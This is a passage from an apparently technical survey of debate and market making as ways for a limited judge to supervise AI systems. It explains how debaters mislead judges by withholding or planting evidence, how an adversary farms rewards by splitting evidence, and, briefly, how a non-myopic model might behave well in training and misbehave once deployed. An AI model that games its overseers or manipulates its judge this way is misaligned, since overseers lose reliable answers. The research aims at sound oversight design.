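This is the right calculation if the features were chosen at random. A judge who allowed for strategic selection would also draw conclusions from what the debaters left out, but this one doesn't. The digit judge had the same weakness because it was trained only on randomly chosen pixels.

Under the payment formula for graded answers, each debater wants the judge's final belief close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The debater with the higher answer therefore pushes the belief up throughout, and the other pushes it down. With best play on both sides, only the speaking order affects where the belief ends:

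- L = max min max min … max min f̂, when the debater pushing up speaks first
- U = min max min max … min max f̂, when the debater pushing down speaks first

Each "max" or "min" stands for one of the 2N turns. L is never greater than U, because the last speaker can react to everything the other has revealed.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from L to U. Averaged over the two speaking orders, a debater's payoff is the distance of the opponent's answer from this range minus the distance of the debater's own answer. Suppose L is 0.4 and U is 0.6, and Alice answers 0.5 while Bob answers 0.9. If Bob speaks second, the belief ends at 0.6 and he gets 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If Alice speaks second, it ends at 0.4 and he gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. His average is −0.3, because Alice's answer is inside the range and his is 0.3 above it. If both debaters then argue well, any answer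 inside the range is therefore a dominant strategy, and all such answers are equally good.

An equilibrium can produce any answer from L to U, and the true answer may lie outside this range. The worst error is therefore the distance from the true answer to the farther of L and U. The debate is truth-promoting only if L and U both equal the true answer.

This is guaranteed when the question depends on at most N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them alone, and the judge will know the answer whatever the other debater says. So neither debater can keep the judge's belief away from the truth, and both ends of the range equal the true answer.

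### One fact too few

The guarantee can fail if the question depends on N + 1 features. Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and that for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds.

Their example of an unfair question is a conjunction, which is true only if all its parts are. Suppose an aircraft has passed ten safety checks, and the question is whether it passed all ten. The judge thinks each check was equally likely to be passed or failed. Alice needs all ten results to prove a "yes" but can reveal only five, and Bob uses his five turns to reveal irrelevant facts. Five checks remain unseen, so the judge ends up giving "yes" a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 3%. If the aircraft had failed even one check, Bob could have proved a "no" by revealing that result.

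At equilibrium nobody defends the truth here. Both debaters can work out where the belief will end, so both answer 1/32.

If each debater had nine turns, Alice could reveal nine passes and the belief would end at 1/2. So one missing fact causes an error of only 1/2 when the features are like fair coins. To get an error of 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability and count it as a pass only if it is exactly 1. The judge assigns zero probability to an unrevealed feature being exactly 1, so the belief stays at 0 until Alice has revealed every feature.

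If the judge's probabilities are right, only one aircraft in 1,024 passes all ten checks. In every other case Bob reveals a failed check and the judge gets the right answer, so the average error with five turns each is less than 0.001. But Kovařík and Carey warn that large errors might become normal with a biased judge. If each check really has a 99% pass rate, about 90% of aircraft pass all ten. A judge who still thought each result was a coin toss would give each of those aircraft only a 3% chance of passing all ten.

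An exclusive-or question asks whether an odd number of features equal 1. Debate on such a question goes wrong in every world, even when the judge's probabilities are right. The game with two lamps was the smallest case. With any N + 1 features that are like fair coins, either debater can keep the judge's probability at 1/2 by talking about something else. The same function can also defeat traders in a prediction market.

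### A belief that flips with every fact

The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Kovařík and Carey get this pattern by changing the judge's expectations in the exclusive-or question. Suppose it depends on ten features, and the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being 1. In fact all ten are 1. Ten is even, so the true answer is 0. As the debaters reveal relevant features, the judge's belief that the answer is 1 changes as follows:

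| Features shown to be 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the answer is 1 | 9% | 92% | 7% | 93% | 6% | 95% | 4% |

After each surprise, the judge still expects all the remaining features to be 0. The judge is therefore confident in an opinion at every point and reverses that opinion at the next.

An adversary rewarded for swings would score about 5.2 from these six, although the belief has moved only from 9% to 4% overall. A debater rewarded according to the final belief gains nothing from the early reversals and only needs to be able to make the last one. If each debater has three turns and both play well, the belief ends at about 93% when the debater trying to raise it speaks last, and at about 7% when the other does.

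Kovařík and Carey suggest using this last-mover advantage as a warning sign. When both debaters give optimal answers a₁ and a₂, the second speaker can expect to win |a₁ − a₂|. In the example, if Alice answers 0.07 and Bob answers 0.93, the second speaker wins 0.86 and the first loses the same amount. The advantage can be as large as U − L, and the worst error is at least half of that, since the truth can't be close to both ends of the range. The worst error is exactly half only if the truth lies at the midpoint. So if swapping the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Choosing the order at random makes the game fair to both debaters but doesn't reduce the error.

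The digit results fit this rule. Irving and colleagues found that with answers fixed in advance, the honest player won about 3 percentage points more often when it moved second. When the liar could change its answer, moving second helped the honest player by 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four, and the honest player won least often in those games. Some of the gap may come from how the players search. In a later re-implementation, the second player's advantage was large with little search and mostly disappeared with more, perhaps because the second player has fewer moves to look ahead.

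A small advantage from speaking order is much weaker evidence that a debate works. In the aircraft debate and the exclusive-or with fair coins, the speaking order makes no difference, yet the judge gets the wrong answer. Real debates can also favour the first speaker, who gets to frame the question.

### A planted problem

Bob can also use up Alice's turns by raising problems that she has to answer. Kovařík and Carey illustrate this by multiplying a question f by a function S of two further features, x and y. S is 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and 1 otherwise. For example, f could be the strength of a bridge, where x = 1 means the bridge has a crack and y = 1 means the crack has been repaired.

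At first the judge can ignore S, because each feature could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the chance that x is exactly 1 is zero. But suppose this bridge has a crack that someone has repaired. When Bob reveals the crack, the judge's belief falls to 0, because the judge considers a repair as unlikely as the crack was. Alice has to use a turn to reveal the repair. That returns the belief to where it was, but leaves her one fewer turn for the facts that decide whether the bridge is strong.

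Kovařík and Carey add more such pairs to the question. If the bridge has more repaired cracks than Alice has turns, and Bob speaks last, he can always end by revealing a crack whose repair she hasn't mentioned. They also consider repairs that take several facts to establish. If each repair takes three facts and each player has five turns, Bob can reveal two cracks in two turns, but Alice would need six to establish both repairs. The judge then concludes that a safe bridge is unsafe, even though Bob has said nothing false.

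Longer debates solve the problem in principle, because the guarantee applies again once each debater can reveal every relevant feature. But every crack adds to the number of relevant features, and a judge with limited patience would stop listening before the debaters had revealed them all.

### Ten weak arguments against three strong ones

Many practical decisions involve weighing pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey model these as debates with independent evidence. The question has a yes-or-no answer that the judge can't observe, and each fact makes "yes" more or less likely. Given the answer, learning one fact doesn't change the probability of another.

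The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If the judge believes "yes" with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 1/2. A fact's strength is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the fact is under the answer it supports than under the other. A fact of strength 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and a fact of strength 2 about 7.4 times. By Bayes' rule, the judge adds the strengths of the facts for "yes" to the log-odds and subtracts the strengths of those against.

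The best strategy is then obvious: each debater reveals its strongest arguments, whatever the other does. The speaking order doesn't matter, so L equals U, and there is only one optimal answer. It has the log-odds

starting log-odds + strength of the N best arguments for − strength of the N best arguments against

This rules out flipping beliefs and last-mover advantage, but the answer can still be badly wrong. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. There are ten arguments of strength 1 in its favour and three of strength 2 against. All the evidence gives 10 − 6 = 4, or a probability of about 98% that the car is good, which is the true answer in the model. The result of the debate depends on how many arguments each side may use.

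| Arguments per debater | For | Against | Log-odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 98% |

When each side makes three arguments, the judge ends up almost certain that a good car is bad. The judge weighs every argument correctly but never hears most of the evidence for the car, because the rules give both sides the same number of turns. One argument each would have misled the judge less. Extra rounds bring the judge closer to the truth only after the critic runs out of objections and has to fill its turns with irrelevant facts.

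Kovařík and Carey measure the error by the evidence not yet revealed. After three rounds, the car's defender still has unused arguments worth 7 and the critic has none, so the judge's log-odds are too low by 7. The error would be small if both sides had little left or similar amounts. They conclude that such debates can be approximately truth-promoting long before the debaters have revealed everything. Whether they are depends on how the evidence is distributed, and it is unfavourable for one side to have many weak arguments and the other a few strong ones.

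If debaters start with their strongest arguments, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose each debater has five turns, one says the car is certainly good, and the other says it is certainly bad. After three rounds, the log-odds that the car is good are −3. The last argument for the car had strength 1, so the remaining two can add at most 2, which is too little to get back to even. The judge can stop there without changing who wins, but the wrong side still wins, so stopping early saves time without making the result more accurate.

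If the judge knows the total number of relevant facts, it can also calculate an upper bound on the error in its belief. In the debate with three arguments each, seven of the thirteen facts remain unseen, and the stronger of the two sides' final arguments had strength 2. The log-odds could therefore be off by as much as 14, which allows almost any answer. The bound is more useful when the later arguments are very weak.

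### Revealing a fact one digit at a time

A statement may convey only part of a fact, such as the city a person lives in but not the street. In another version of the model, Kovařík and Carey write each feature as a binary number and let a debater reveal one digit per turn, starting with the first. Each digit halves the range in which that feature can lie.

They can guarantee an approximate answer if the features matter less and less. Suppose that changing the first feature can alter the answer by at most L/2, the second by L/4, the third by L/8 and so on, and that a smaller change to a feature has a proportionally smaller effect. (Here L is a fixed number that describes the question, not the lower end of the range.) In that case they state that the debate is truth-promoting to within

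L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With 100 statements from each debater, the error is at most L/1,024.

To reach this accuracy, a debater uses most of its turns on the features that matter most. If N = 1 + 2 + … + n, the debater can reveal n digits of the first feature, n − 1 of the second, and so on down to one digit of the nth. The opponent can't undo this because it can only reveal more true digits.

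The calculation in the proof gives a maximum error of L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the simpler formula slightly understates this error for some short debates. With ten statements each, n is 4, and the calculation gives 0.19L while the formula gives 0.125L. The formula holds for 100 statements. Both figures fall quickly as the debate gets longer, even though the judge never learns all the features.

The result depends on importance declining in a known way. In the aircraft question, all ten checks matter equally and a single failure reverses the answer, so neither debater could get close to the truth by concentrating on the first few checks.

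### What changes when debaters can make broader claims

A feature debate doesn't allow the kind of claim that made the addition game work. If Alice could say that the aircraft had passed all ten checks, Bob would have to name one that it had failed, and the judge would only need to look at that one. For an exclusive-or, she could say whether each half of the list contains an odd number of 1s, and Bob would have to dispute her claim about one half. Both questions would then be easy for a judge who follows the rules and decides against whoever made the false claim.

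Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate. In their example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch in the middle is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The cat's defender then says a certain pixel is white, which would be impossible on a brown dog's ear. The dog's defender answers that the pixel is brown, and the judge can settle the debate by looking at it. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, which should be easier to keep consistent when they describe the real picture. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling these commitments with a Bayesian network, which represents how facts depend on one another, but note that such networks take a lot of computation and are hard to obtain.

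People at OpenAI played a similar game informally, with human debaters and a human judge. Irving and colleagues argue that the limit of one pixel is not serious. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so he concedes that she is right if he doesn't reveal it. In their example, Alice truthfully points out a cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the narrow rectangle she has drawn around the green area, and Bob has to invent another explanation.

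The honest player usually won. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie takes time and the liar would otherwise have had little chance. These games were informal, and a strong AI system may be better than a person at improvising a consistent lie.

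## Choosing the judge's rule when each side may raise few points

Kovařík and Carey's judge treated the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. A judge can learn more by announcing in advance which arguments will win, because a debater who then fails to produce the winning argument probably doesn't have it. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out the best rule to announce for a very small debate. More recently, researchers have studied how hard it is to find a good rule for larger debates.

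### Five reports, of which the judge can hear two

In one of their examples, Alice argues that television channel A is better than channel B, and Bob argues the opposite. An expert has written five reports, each naming the better channel for a different weekday. Alice and Bob have read all five. The judge has read none and wants to pick the channel that at least three reports favour. Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states.

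A debater can show a report that favours its own channel, but can't misquote one or show one that favours the other side. If the judge had time for three reports, they could ask Alice for three in her favour, but they have time for only two. A judge who heard one report from each side and took both at face value would have to toss a coin in 30 of the 32 states, and would be wrong in 15 of them on average.

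Glazer and Rubinstein compare three ways of using the two slots. In each, the judge announces a rule, and the debaters then play as well as they can under it.

| Procedure | A best rule | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone shows two reports | she wins with two from Monday to Wednesday, or with Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Both show one report at the same time | Alice wins unless Bob's day is next to hers (Friday counts as next to Monday) | 5 |
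| Alice shows one report, then Bob shows one | Bob wins if his day is on a list of answers to hers | 3 |

If Alice speaks alone and any two favourable reports are enough, she wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two reports favour her. Requiring the two reports to come from consecutive days cuts the errors to five. The rule in the table cuts them to four by accepting only two reports from the first three days or both reports from the last two. Anyone with three favourable reports must have such a pair, so Alice never loses when she is right. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favour her and they form one of the four accepted pairs.

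When both sides show a report at the same time, the debate can turn into a game of matching pennies. Suppose only Monday's and Tuesday's reports favour Alice. Bob can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but he has to choose without knowing which report she will show. Both randomize, and Alice wins half the time though she should lose. Something similar happens in ten states, so the judge makes five errors on average.

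The best result comes from taking turns, with this list of answers:

| Alice shows | Bob wins if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wins if she has a day and every day that would answer it. She wrongly wins when she has only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday. She wrongly loses when she has Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob can then answer each one.

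No other list does better. Any list gives Alice at most five winning sets of days, one for each opening. A winning set of one day gives her five wrong wins. A pair gives her one wrong win but covers three of the ten states in which exactly three reports favour her, while a set of three days covers only one. Two pairs and three triples therefore cover at most nine of the ten states, which makes at least three errors (two wrong wins and one uncovered state). One pair and four triples cover at most seven, which makes at least four errors, and five triples leave at least five states uncovered. Three or more pairs give at least three wrong wins.

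### Why a reply's force depends on what it answers

Under the best rule, whether Monday beats Wednesday depends on which is shown first, even though all five reports carry the same weight. Alice wins if she shows Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, and she also wins if she shows Wednesday and he answers with Monday.

This is because the judge can draw an inference from Bob's choice. Tuesday would have beaten Monday, so if Bob answers with Wednesday instead, Tuesday must favour Alice. Alice then has two reports to Bob's one, and she is right in three of the four states that remain possible. If Bob answers with Tuesday, five states are consistent with both debaters playing their best, and Alice is right in only one of them.

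Under every optimal rule for this debate, which argument wins depends on the order in at least one pair. If order never mattered, the list would need exactly one winning answer for each of the ten pairs of days, but a rule with only three errors can have at most eight winning answers.

Glazer and Rubinstein think people already argue somewhat like this. They asked 58 students in Tel Aviv whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. In a debate about education in the world's capitals, half of another 38 students chose Manila from four cities to answer evidence about Bangkok. A distant reply may sound like an admission that the speaker has no closer one. But the model explains only why some replies should count for more than others, not why closer ones should, since one could swap the names of the days in the table without adding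 errors.

### What the judge gains by committing first

The judge is the leader in a Stackelberg game and might gain by breaking the announced rule once the arguments are in. Glazer and Rubinstein show in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that, under the three-error rule, the judge can't do better by departing from the rule if the debaters play their best against it. The rule is therefore also an equilibrium of the game in which the judge makes no commitment.

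That game also has worse equilibria. In one, Alice shows the first day that favours her, and Bob shows the first later day that favours him. The judge infers which side the skipped days favour, counts the reports for each side and gives ties to Alice. If only Monday and Tuesday favour Alice, she shows Monday and Bob shows Wednesday. The judge correctly infers that Tuesday favours Alice, counts two reports for her and one for Bob, and picks the wrong channel. This equilibrium has seven errors, more than if Alice had spoken alone under the best rule. By committing to a rule, the judge can choose the three-error equilibrium instead of hoping that the debaters settle on it.

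The judge can also announce a deliberately demanding rule in advance. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives the example of a speaker who claims to have beaten the population average over two tasks but can show only one result. If the judge accepts any result in the top half, a quarter of verdicts are wrong, because a speaker with one good result and one terrible one is accepted. If the judge accepts only results in the top third, a sixth of verdicts are wrong, the lowest possible rate.

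When a single speaker chooses the evidence, the judge provably never needs to randomize the verdict. Randomizing can help when the judge chooses what to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the speaker makes claims about two aspects and the judge then checks at most one. A speaker who knew in advance which one the judge would check could lie freely about the other. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (2014) extends the point to longer questioning, which helps the judge only if the speaker can't predict the questions.

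### Finding a good rule for a larger debate

The weekday debate is small enough to solve by hand. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies the general case. The judge knows which scenarios are possible, how likely each is, and which arguments each debater would have in it, but not which scenario is real. For every pair of arguments, the judge announces the probability that each side wins. The debaters then choose their arguments at the same time. Longer debates fit the model if a debater's whole plan counts as one argument, but this can vastly increase the number of pairs the judge's rule must cover.

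They define three classes of game:

- In a common knowledge debate game, each debater knows all the arguments that both sides have. Some wrong verdicts may cost the judge more than others, and a rule's error is the expected cost.
- A common knowledge distinguishing debate game is a special case in which either debater is equally likely to be the one who should win. The error is then the probability that the wrong one does.
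- In a private information distinguishing debate game, each debater knows its own arguments and whether it should win, but not which arguments the other has.

In all three, a computer can calculate a given rule's error in polynomial time by finding the values of zero-sum games. Finding the best rule is much harder, because even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for NP-complete problems.

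The proof turns satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, into a debate. The problem is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they meet every condition on a list, such as "x is true or y is false". In the debate, the judge has to favour one value of each variable as a winning argument for the first debater. For each condition, there is also a scenario in which the first debater has only the values that violate it and ought to lose. The judge can get every scenario right only if the favoured values satisfy every condition.

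Random verdicts can help here, unlike in the case of one speaker with chosen evidence. In one small game, Heckett and Conitzer give a rule that sometimes decides by coin toss and has an error of 5%, while every rule without coin tosses has an error of at least 5.6%.

### Highlighting arguments at random

The hardness result concerns perfect rules and exact optima. A judge can often get close to perfect with a rule drawn at random, provided the side that should win has many more arguments available.

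Heckett and Conitzer illustrate this with a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Any of 200 historical periods might contain a relevant case. The politician believes that 32 cases support one side and 8 the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists know all the cases, and each may present four. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing just from seeing them.

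There are 35,960 ways to pick four cases from 32, but only 70 ways to pick four from 8. For each economist separately, the politician goes through every possible set of four and highlights it with a probability of about 0.45%. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin to decide which wins, and publishes all the results before the debate.

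The economist with 32 cases will have about 162 highlighted sets to choose from. The other will have 0.3 on average, and usually none. Suppose the weaker side has two. Each of the stronger side's sets beats both with probability 1/4, so the chance that none of the 162 does is (3/4)¹⁶², which is negligible. Across all possibilities, at least one rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035% of the time.

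This works because the stronger side knows what its opponent could present and can choose a set that beats all of it. If the debaters don't know each other's options, the judge can rank every possible argument for each side at random and let the higher-ranked one win. Each debater then just plays its highest-ranked argument. If the side that should win has m arguments and the other has n, the average error over random rankings is

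n / (m + n)

For the two economists this is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%, which is still small but more than fifty times the bound for debaters who know each other's options.

The gap grows with the ratio m/n. With common knowledge, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any fixed power of n/m. With private information, it can fall only in proportion to n/m, because Heckett and Conitzer construct games in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

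One such game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The debater who should lose has one of the three moves, chosen at random. If the debater who should win has only the move that beats it, the judge can apply the usual rules and never err. If that debater has all three moves but can't see the opponent's, it doesn't know which to play, and the judge errs at least a sixth of the time under any rule. Having more arguments therefore hurts the debater who should win, which can't happen when both sides know each other's options.

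### How much rests on the assumptions

Both models require the judge to verify whatever the debaters present. If Bob could invent reports in the weekday debate, he would always claim the winning answer and win in all 32 states, including the half where he should lose. The politician checks all eight cases and rules against any economist whose case does not support their side.

Banning unproven claims also makes the judge less accurate. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the judge could ask Alice to name three days that favour her, and let Bob win only if he shows that one of them favours him. This debate, which uses the same idea as the addition game, produces no errors and needs only one report. The three errors therefore result from allowing only individual pieces of evidence. They also disappear if Alice may concede a day and the list includes suitable answers to concessions.

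A more serious restriction is that someone must list the possible arguments and their probabilities before the debate. For the politician, this means publishing a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns so that the economists can find their best moves. Preparing for the debate therefore takes a great deal of effort, even though listening to it takes little. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules compactly, and when debaters given a compact description would play well. Their bounds also depend on the correct side having more arguments. If a false answer has ten weak points in its favour and the true one has three decisive ones, a random ranking favours the false answer.

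Rules that people can state in ordinary words may be much worse than the optimum. For the five capitals, Glazer and Rubinstein consider a judge who can distinguish only Far Eastern cities from the rest. With turn-taking, the best rule is to answer a city with another from the same group, which leads to seven errors. Letting one debater present two cities from the same group leads to only four. So the advantage of hearing an opponent disappears in this case if the judge can't use the full list of answers.

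The judge must also apply the rule exactly, because the debaters will exploit any slip they can predict. If the judge in the weekday debate wrongly accepts Wednesday as an answer to Monday, the errors rise from three to four. If the judge instead forgets that Tuesday answers Monday, Alice wins every time she has Monday, and the errors double to six. Real judges may not follow such a list. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had both sides speak at once, because earlier evidence suggested that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker.

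Some evidence suggests that committing to a rule works against real people, though only with one speaker. In the laboratory games of *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), a sender knew two numbers and wanted to be accepted, while the receiver wanted to accept only if the sum was high enough. Receivers earned more when they could see one of the numbers than when they had only the sender's word. They did not commit to a rule, but one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules would have been close to the best reply to what the senders did. That rule accepts a sender who claims a high enough sum and backs the claim with a high enough number. Its single threshold is far easier to remember and apply than a list of answers for every opening.

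## Market making, which pays an adversary for changing the predicted verdict

A listener can pay a self-interested expert each time the expert changes the listener's mind, without announcing in advance what evidence would be convincing. Katja Grace proposed this in *How to buy a truth from a liar*, and Hubinger's market making applies a similar idea to training AI systems.

### Paying a liar for each change of mind

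Grace imagines a buyer with a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan, and an expert whom the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. So the buyer offers a fixed sum for each change of mind within a set period. If the expert stopped while the buyer held the wrong view, the expert would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more. The expert therefore does best by leaving the buyer with the right answer, though perhaps not with all the evidence.

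Suppose there are eight facts, each of strength 1 on the log-odds scale used for the car. Five favour the plan and three count against it. The buyer starts slightly against the plan, at −0.5, and would reach +1.5, a clear yes, after hearing everything. An expert who showed all eight at once would earn one payment. An expert who alternated facts for and against would change the buyer's mind with each of the first seven and earn seven payments. The eighth fact would leave the buyer at yes.

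If the buyer has time for only six facts, the expert can earn at most six payments, and the same tactic earns all six. But six changes of mind always return the buyer to the original answer, which is no. So Grace's argument only works if the buyer can take in whatever evidence is left, which a bounded judge often can't.

The buyer might also cheat by listening to everything and never admitting a change of mind. Grace proposes tying the buyer's official view to an action. If the period ends while the official view is yes, the buyer has to follow the plan, so a buyer who only pretends to believe yes must act against their real view. Where no action depends on the question, the buyer can commit to a bet. The expert doesn't need to share the buyer's values, or even understand them, so Grace thinks the scheme works for questions about what one ought to do. But the payments must be large enough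 to outweigh whatever the expert would gain by misleading the buyer.

According to *AI safety via market making*, Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme untenable because a far-sighted liar would split its information into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments. Suppose the evidence consists of two studies of strength 2, one for the plan and one against, and the buyer starts at −0.1. If the expert shows the studies whole, they change the buyer's mind twice. If the expert cuts each into ten pieces of strength 0.2 and alternates them, the buyer's belief moves back and forth between 47.5% and 52.5%, and the expert collects twenty payments, or more if the pieces are smaller.

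Paying by the size of each swing limits how much the adversary can gain by dividing the evidence. In this example it would earn 0.79 for the two whole studies and 1.00 for the twenty pieces, and no finer division could earn it more. The gain comes entirely from alternating between pieces that point in opposite directions, because evidence that all points one way earns the same total in one piece or in a hundred.

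### The predictor and the adversary

Hubinger's proposal of 2020 pays by size, and it pays for changes in a forecast of the judge's answer, so the judge doesn't have to report an opinion after every statement. For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and gives the probability p₀ that the judge will say yes at the end.
2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, adds a statement meant to move the forecast as far as possible.
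3. The predictor reads the question with the statement added and gives a new forecast, p₁.
4. The two models repeat this until the forecasts stop changing or the adversary has made T statements.
5. The judge reads all the statements and gives a final probability of yes, h.
6. Both models learn from the result. After many questions, the developers keep the predictor to answer new ones and throw the adversary away.

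Each model has a loss, which is a number that training tries to make smaller. At step t the losses are

predictor: −h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

adversary: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is smallest when pₜ equals h. The adversary's loss is the negative of the swing's size, so a larger swing is better for it. After the last statement, either h or one extra forecast takes the place of pₜ₊₁.

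Here is a made-up run with three statements, at the end of which the judge gives yes a probability of 0.8:

| Statements so far | Forecast | Predictor's loss | Adversary's reward for the next statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.500 | – |

The first forecast counts as much as the last, so training pushes the predictor to forecast 0.8 before it has seen any statement. If it learns to do so and to keep that forecast, the adversary gets no reward. The developers can then ask the predictor a question and get the answer that the judge would have reached after an argument, without running one.

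For open questions, the predictor gives a probability for every text the judge might write as an answer. The adversary's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the old forecast predicts the new one. This reward is larger for moving a forecast away from confidence than for moving it toward confidence by the same amount. On a yes-or-no question, the reward for moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 would be 0.37, while the reward for moving it back would be 0.51.

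### What a stable forecast should mean

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose "yes" shares cost $0.40, "no" shares cost $0.60, and a trader has $100 and a way to influence the event. If the trader can raise its probability to 0.6, the best plan is to buy 250 "yes" shares first. They will be worth $150 on average, a profit of $50. If the trader can only lower the probability to 0.2, $100 buys about 167 "no" shares, which will be worth $133 on average. In general, with a budget B, a price p and a new probability q, the trader ends up with an average of

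B × max( q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

A bigger move in either direction earns more profit. Hubinger notes that the profit is nearly the distance between q and p, but with a different slope on each side. In the example, raising the probability by 0.2 earns as much as lowering it by 0.3. His adversary's loss treats both directions alike.

Suppose the price in such a market is steady. Anyone able to move the event's probability away from the price could have made money by doing so, so Hubinger infers that the price already accounts for every available way to influence the event, including those nobody has used. In market making, the event is the judge saying yes, statements are the means of influence, and the predictor sets the price. A stable forecast would then show what the judge would think after hearing every argument for and against.

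Hubinger argues that this should bring the judge's answer closer to a considered view than debate does, at least on open questions. A debate covers the best arguments for two positions, while the adversary can raise any position that might convince the judge. But the forecast is still only of what the judge would believe, and Hubinger accepts that, as in debate, false arguments may convince the judge more than true ones.

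Stability also guarantees only that, as he puts it, no *single* further statement should move the forecast much. In the game with two lamps, showing the judge one lamp leaves the belief at 1/2, so an adversary who can show only one lamp per statement earns nothing by showing the first. The forecast could stay at 1/2 forever, even though two statements together would settle the question.

### Why the adversary has to be short-sighted

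An adversary that looked ahead might show the first lamp for the sake of the second, but it would also have Christiano's reason to ration its evidence. Hubinger therefore requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it should maximise its reward for the present statement and ignore later ones. A myopic adversary trying to raise the forecast should present all the evidence for a higher forecast at once, because it gains nothing by holding any back.

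Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage. He thinks nearly every proposal for training safe AI needs some kind of myopia. Debate needs debaters that care only about the current debate, because one that cared about all its debates might behave well in training to get deployed and then misbehave. But debaters still have to plan several statements ahead, and it is hard to tell from a system's workings whether its planning stops at the end of the debate. A market-making adversary shouldn't plan ahead at all, so an inspector would only have to detect whether it does.

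The predictor must be myopic too. Its forecasts can affect what the judge believes, for instance when the judge consults it, so it could learn to make the judge easier to predict. Hubinger would therefore add a second term to each model's loss, the probability that the model is not myopic, as estimated by the judge with the predictor's help. Hubinger hopes this help will improve as the predictor does, but during training the judge would have to rely on a partly trained predictor to detect the predictor's own faults. Training would also have to include many questions about such faults.

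### Statements that the judge must check alone

Even with a myopic adversary, market making does much worse than debate at adding up the eight numbers. The adversary is rewarded for moving the forecast, so it may say that the first four numbers add up to 33 or 34, whichever moves the forecast further, and there is no opponent to object. The judge therefore has no reason to believe a subtotal unless the adversary has built it up from the list, starting with 7 + 12 = 19, then adding 5, and so on. This takes seven statements for eight numbers and N − 1 for a list of N numbers, which is more than a million for the list that a debate could settle with nineteen choices.

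In debate the judge has to tell which of two arguments is better, but in market making the judge has to reach the right answer from the statements. Of the complexity classes above, market making covers only NP, like direct judging, while debate covers PSPACE. Much longer transcripts could narrow this gap, but training would then require far more resources.

### Citing the predictor's other answers

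One way out is to let statements cite the predictor. The judge accepts two kinds of statement about a sum:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

These citations require the adversary to be able to query the predictor on any question, and Hubinger revised his procedure to allow this. Suppose the predictor gives 33 and 35 for the two halves of the list but 70 for the whole. The adversary cites the halves, the judge checks that 33 + 35 = 68, and the forecast moves to 68. The adversary earns a reward for this change, and the predictor learns to predict 68 from the start.

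The argument for longer lists is by induction. The predictor must get lists of one number right, because otherwise the adversary could profit by correcting it. If the predictor gets all shorter lists right, only the statement that leads to the true total can change its forecast for the next length. So the forecast is right at every length, and a single statement would be enough to correct an error, however long the list.

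The same reasoning would let market making answer any yes-or-no question that a computer program can settle in finite time, a class called R that is larger than both PSPACE and NEXP. The comparison with debate may be unfair, because debate would also gain a lot if the debaters could take correct answers to all smaller questions for granted. In defence of the claim, the induction establishes those smaller answers, so they are not an extra assumption. A debate also has to fit into a transcript that the judge can read, while in market making a citation of a smaller answer replaces the whole argument for it.

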